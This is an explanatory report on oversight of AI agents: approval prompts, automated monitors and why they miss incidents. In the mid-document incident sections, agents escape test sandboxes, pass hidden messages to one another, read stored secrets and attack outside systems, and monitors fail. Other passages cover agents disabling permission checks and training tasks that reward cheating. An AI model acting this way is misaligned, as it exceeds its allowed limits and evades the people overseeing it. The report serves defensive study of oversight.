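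In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. A tired person's clicks would teach it to allow too much.

People who are generally careful aren't necessarily careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because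 a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, though they may just be more cautious people.

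Usage records in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) show that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

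*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They mostly gave it small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result.

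Both accounts can be true, because most interruptions have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. An interruption can also come too late, because it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

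### Fewer and larger decisions

One alternative, which some developers would prefer, is to ask people about a whole plan or a finished block of work instead of each command. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and 2 more wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

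Developers can also judge a plan better than a command, because they know what they are trying to build but may not know what every option in a command does. Making a single decision about 50 actions leaves them time to think, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that they use that time.

But asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only 10 actions picked out by a model, including all 7 unrequested ones.

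The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and the second 53.9%, even though the share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after several hundred. Some people who approved may also have wanted the insurance.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Yan points out that "ask", which looks like a cautious compromise, leaves the decision to the moment when people are most likely to say yes.

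Plan review has a different weakness, because an agent may not follow its plan. Several of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a plan to add up the invoices and send the totals would have looked harmless, because the supplier's note changed what the agent did only after work had begun. Plan review therefore still needs a check on the agent's actions, either by a classifier or by a person who compares the result with the plan.

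### What people lose when they stop seeing each action

A person who no longer sees individual actions can't use information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to cancel "my job" and tried to delete the computing job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is designed to block such a guess, but the user might have recognised at once whose job it was.

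People may also stop learning how their own systems work. Of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig*, 12 worried about losing their understanding of their code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loss weakens the skills oversight depends on, so a person who delegates for long enough may be unable to judge a plan or take over after a failure. They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve whatever reads smoothly may teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

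The paper's proposals include reviewing related actions in batches, enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting errors. The paper also suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, but notes that this is a form of workplace surveillance. It argues for these measures but doesn't test them.

Without approval prompts, a log may be the only way to find out what an agent did. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, while 58% of those in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted lasting records or audit logs. But someone has to read the logs, and 42% in the same survey said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

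## Automated monitors that watch AI systems

AI agents produce far more logs than people can read, so the largest AI companies have other models read them. These monitors look for signs that an agent has deceived someone, worked around a restriction or damaged something, and they pass a small share of the records to people. A record usually includes the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

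### From millions of records to a few dozen

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor in which a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full records of the coding agents that the company's own staff used. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of this traffic and that the company aimed to send the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of records, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which is meant for rare problems such as coherent scheming.

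That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to examine properly. If the monitor read 20 million records, it raised such an alert for one in 20,000. The queue may be this short because the monitor is good at discarding harmless records, or because it discards harmful ones too. It flagged every session that employees had separately reported, but employees can only report what they notice. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, announced that two researchers had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

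Anthropic checks some kinds of internal traffic much more thoroughly than others. The table shows its rates as summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
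| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 records a week reach researchers, who review them by hand.

The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic of which it checked only 0.2%. If the sampling picks whole sessions, each incident had a 1 in 500 chance of being read. If it picks single exchanges, the monitor would read about two from a session of 1,000 and might lack the context to interpret them.

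### Searching old records for break-ins

In July 2026 Anthropic began looking for cases where its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic had a model search about 141,000 records, which turned up three incidents. The search overlooked some other records from tests with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them.

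Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, or 1.9%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would have needed more than 80 years of full-time work.

The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run left one record, only about one flagged record in 1.3 million came from an incident. Such low precision would make a queue useless to human reviewers, but it is tolerable when a model reads it. As a check, the search also had to find the incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This was a fairly easy test, since the search's designers knew what those incidents looked like.

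Anthropic used a similar method on conversations between its models and outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors worked for eleven months without the filters meant to stop a model from helping build a biological weapon. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging of anything they would have flagged, so reviewers received no alarms.

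After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model check everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations covered information that could be used for both harmful and legitimate purposes.

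About 95% of the flagged conversations were set aside as tests or internal work, but those labels don't prove that a conversation was harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff read a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. If 3 of the 378 had come from such a person, the sample would have had only about a 22% chance of including any of them.

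### The alert of 27 June

The best-documented case of people investigating an alarm about AI agents but not acting on it came shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were not supposed to have internet access. They could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and began leaving one another messages there.

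OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had brought Artifactory down, a second alert followed, and staff took the service offline |
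| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and created a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A third alert led staff to stop the tests |

The alert on 27 June reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for a way to connect. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

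Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in. The agents later used a different flaw, after OpenAI had taken the service offline and rebuilt it. But one of the models involved had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that some of its training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. An earlier and broader response might have limited what the model learned. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents eventually used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

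### Why staff let the test continue

OpenAI's report doesn't explain the decision of 27 June. It doesn't mention alarm fatigue, say how many other alerts the on-call staff had received, or suggest that they distrusted this one. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, describes the decision but gives no reason for it. The outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers the agents' behaviour, not that of the people who responded to the alert.

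The responders investigated the alert and correctly identified its source, but then either underestimated what they had found or did not know what to do about it. From the known facts, this doesn't look much like fatigue or overload, since a tired reviewer might have dismissed the alert unread.

The information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. More than a week later, when staff were dealing with the damage to Artifactory, those leaders still did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had seen it on 27 June and another team a month earlier, so escalation had failed at least twice.

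To remedy this, OpenAI is writing rules for which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and clarifying who has the authority to stop a test. It also says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A port sweep is a familiar security problem, but security staff might not have known whether they were responsible for dealing with agents passing notes to one another.

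The alert of 19 July, sent at 12:03 UTC, reported unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI doesn't say why staff reacted differently this time. Staff had learned two weeks earlier that agents could take over Artifactory, which may have made another alert about it look more serious. They did not yet know of any connection with the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

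### Gaps in coverage

A monitor can also miss an incident because nobody has set it to check the relevant records. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work such as ExploitGym. The 99.9% coverage OpenAI announced in March was accurate for coding traffic but did not apply to these tests.

This gap helps explain why, as Forlini reports, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in. But missing coverage can't explain the decision of 27 June, when an alarm sounded and people found the message board.

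Poor coverage explains Anthropic's late discovery of incidents better than ignored alarms do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests had finished. The earliest of its four incidents occurred in January but wasn't found until August. Before that incident was public, the office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that another had gone unnoticed for about three months, and noted that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

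In another case at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, none of this activity was monitored, and people found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this.

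False alarms can create gaps in monitoring. Anthropic does not use its cybersecurity classifiers during cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the intended work. When it later ran them on records of three of the incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. They also flagged the instructions before the model had done anything, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, along with ordinary hacking tests. A more precise monitor might have been usable during the tests.

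### When a real attack looks like a test

A port sweep is a strong warning on an office network, but much less informative during a hacking test. Suppose 1% of hacking tests go beyond their limits, and port sweeps occur in 80% of those and 40% of the others. A sweep then raises the chance that a test has gone beyond its limits from 1% to only about 2%. If the chance of a break-in on an office network is also 1%, and sweeps accompany 80% of break-ins but only 0.1% of ordinary days, a sweep would raise that chance to about 89%.

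Routine testing could therefore have made the alert of 27 June look normal, though OpenAI doesn't say it did. This would explain a relaxed response to the port sweep better than one to the message board, which was never meant to be part of the test. In a hacking test, an alarm for actions the task doesn't require, such as creating an administrator account on a shared service, is more useful than an alarm for hacking in general.

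Responders who know that an alert came from a test know who started the activity, but not whether it has stayed inside the test. On 27 June, the responders were right that the alert came from a test, but that test was the source of the danger.

Automated monitors can also be misled. Auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions, would have blocked only 7% of the actions in one of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic suggests this was because the session looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block.

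### Whether a model can tire

A language model doesn't get bored or tired. If each record goes to a fresh copy, the ten-thousandth review starts from the same state as the first, so earlier false alarms can't make the model less likely to flag a record. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' rate changed.

A model can still do worse on long records because it has to take in more text at once. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, tested language models with questions about a passage placed somewhere in a long input. The models generally did best when the passage was near the beginning or end and worse when it was in the middle. Newer models handle long inputs much better, so those results don't show how a monitor would perform today. But agents' records have also become longer. The runs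 in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and one took more than 1,800 actions.

Splitting a long record into pieces avoids this problem, but the monitor can then miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless, as with the invoices that an agent copied into report.csv. The monitor may need a summary of the earlier steps, but the summary can leave out the step that mattered.

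Even without tiring, a monitor can be wrong in the same way every time. Anthropic tested its existing monitors on three of the incidents:

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the monitor that reads records afterwards would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious software package | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
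| An internal research model breaks into outside systems | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model described the harm itself |

In the first incident, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share flagged rose to about 50%. In the third incident, however, the reasoning was valuable evidence, so neither always including it nor always removing it would have worked best.

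Adding more copies of the same model may not help, because they are likely to miss the same cases. In the test described earlier, five methods built on one model all missed the same 26 attack alerts. Related models may also miss the same cases, because they learned from similar data. This could be a problem for Anthropic and OpenAI, which use their own models to watch their own agents. OpenAI has several models read each record, including older ones, which should help if their mistakes differ.

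A monitor could also learn tired reviewers' mistakes if a company trained it on their decisions, the same risk as with software that learns from users' approvals. Its performance would then look steady, because it would repeat those mistakes at the same rate all day.

### The people at the end of the queue

Automated monitors reduce how many records people must read, but someone still has to decide what to do about the serious ones. Anthropic's checks on its training tasks show how this can go wrong. Models receive rewards for doing well on these tasks, but a badly designed task may reward cheating. Automated monitors flag tasks that may have this flaw, and people decide whether each one does.

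By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and problems were arising faster than it could remove or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems that people then had to fix.

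This is closer to alarm fatigue than the alert of 27 June was, because people wrongly dismissed real alarms while the system was under strain. But Anthropic doesn't say that workload caused those dismissals, and reviewers may instead have misunderstood the flaws. In response, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

OpenAI now notifies staff urgently, at any hour, when its chain-of-thought monitor raises one of the most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. After the 19 July alert, this rule would have called for a pause by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. It would also have called for a pause on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

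Under the new rule, an unresolved alarm stops the agents, whereas previously they could carry on. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. A flood of false alarms would therefore interrupt research instead of hiding an attack. That is safer, but frequent interruptions would give staff a reason to clear alerts hastily or ask for a less sensitive monitor.

OpenAI has a monitor for models that work alone for long periods. When it raises an alarm, it pauses the session and asks the user to look more closely. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. The replay doesn't show how users respond to the pauses. Each pause is another permission prompt,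 which users may learn to click through if most pauses are unnecessary.

### What false alarms cost users

Some monitors block requests without human review. Their false alarms don't add to a reviewer's queue, but users with harmless requests get refusals. Safety classifiers that screen for help with chemical or biological weapons work this way.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an early version of their classifiers that resisted attempts to bypass it but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of a set of artificial attacks and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reports a later system that refused 0.05% of real traffic.

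The two rates aren't fully comparable, because 0.38% is an increase over existing refusals and 0.05% is the share of requests that the new system refused. They amount to roughly 3,800 and 500 refusals per million requests. If 10 of the million requests were dangerous and the classifier caught all of them, about one refusal in 380 would be justified at the higher rate and one in 50 at the lower rate, so most of the refused requests would be harmless in either case.

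That may be an acceptable trade-off for preventing a biological attack, since most users can rephrase a question or look elsewhere. But a biology student is much more likely to trigger such a classifier than someone asking for a recipe, so the rate for people whose legitimate work looks most dangerous can be far higher than the 0.05% average.

Long tasks multiply the cost too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless steps, independently of one another, an agent that takes 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm:

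1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If one flag ends the session, as it can with Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, more than a third of such tasks would fail needlessly. Blocking only the flagged step and letting the agent try another way, as auto mode does, would waste much less work.
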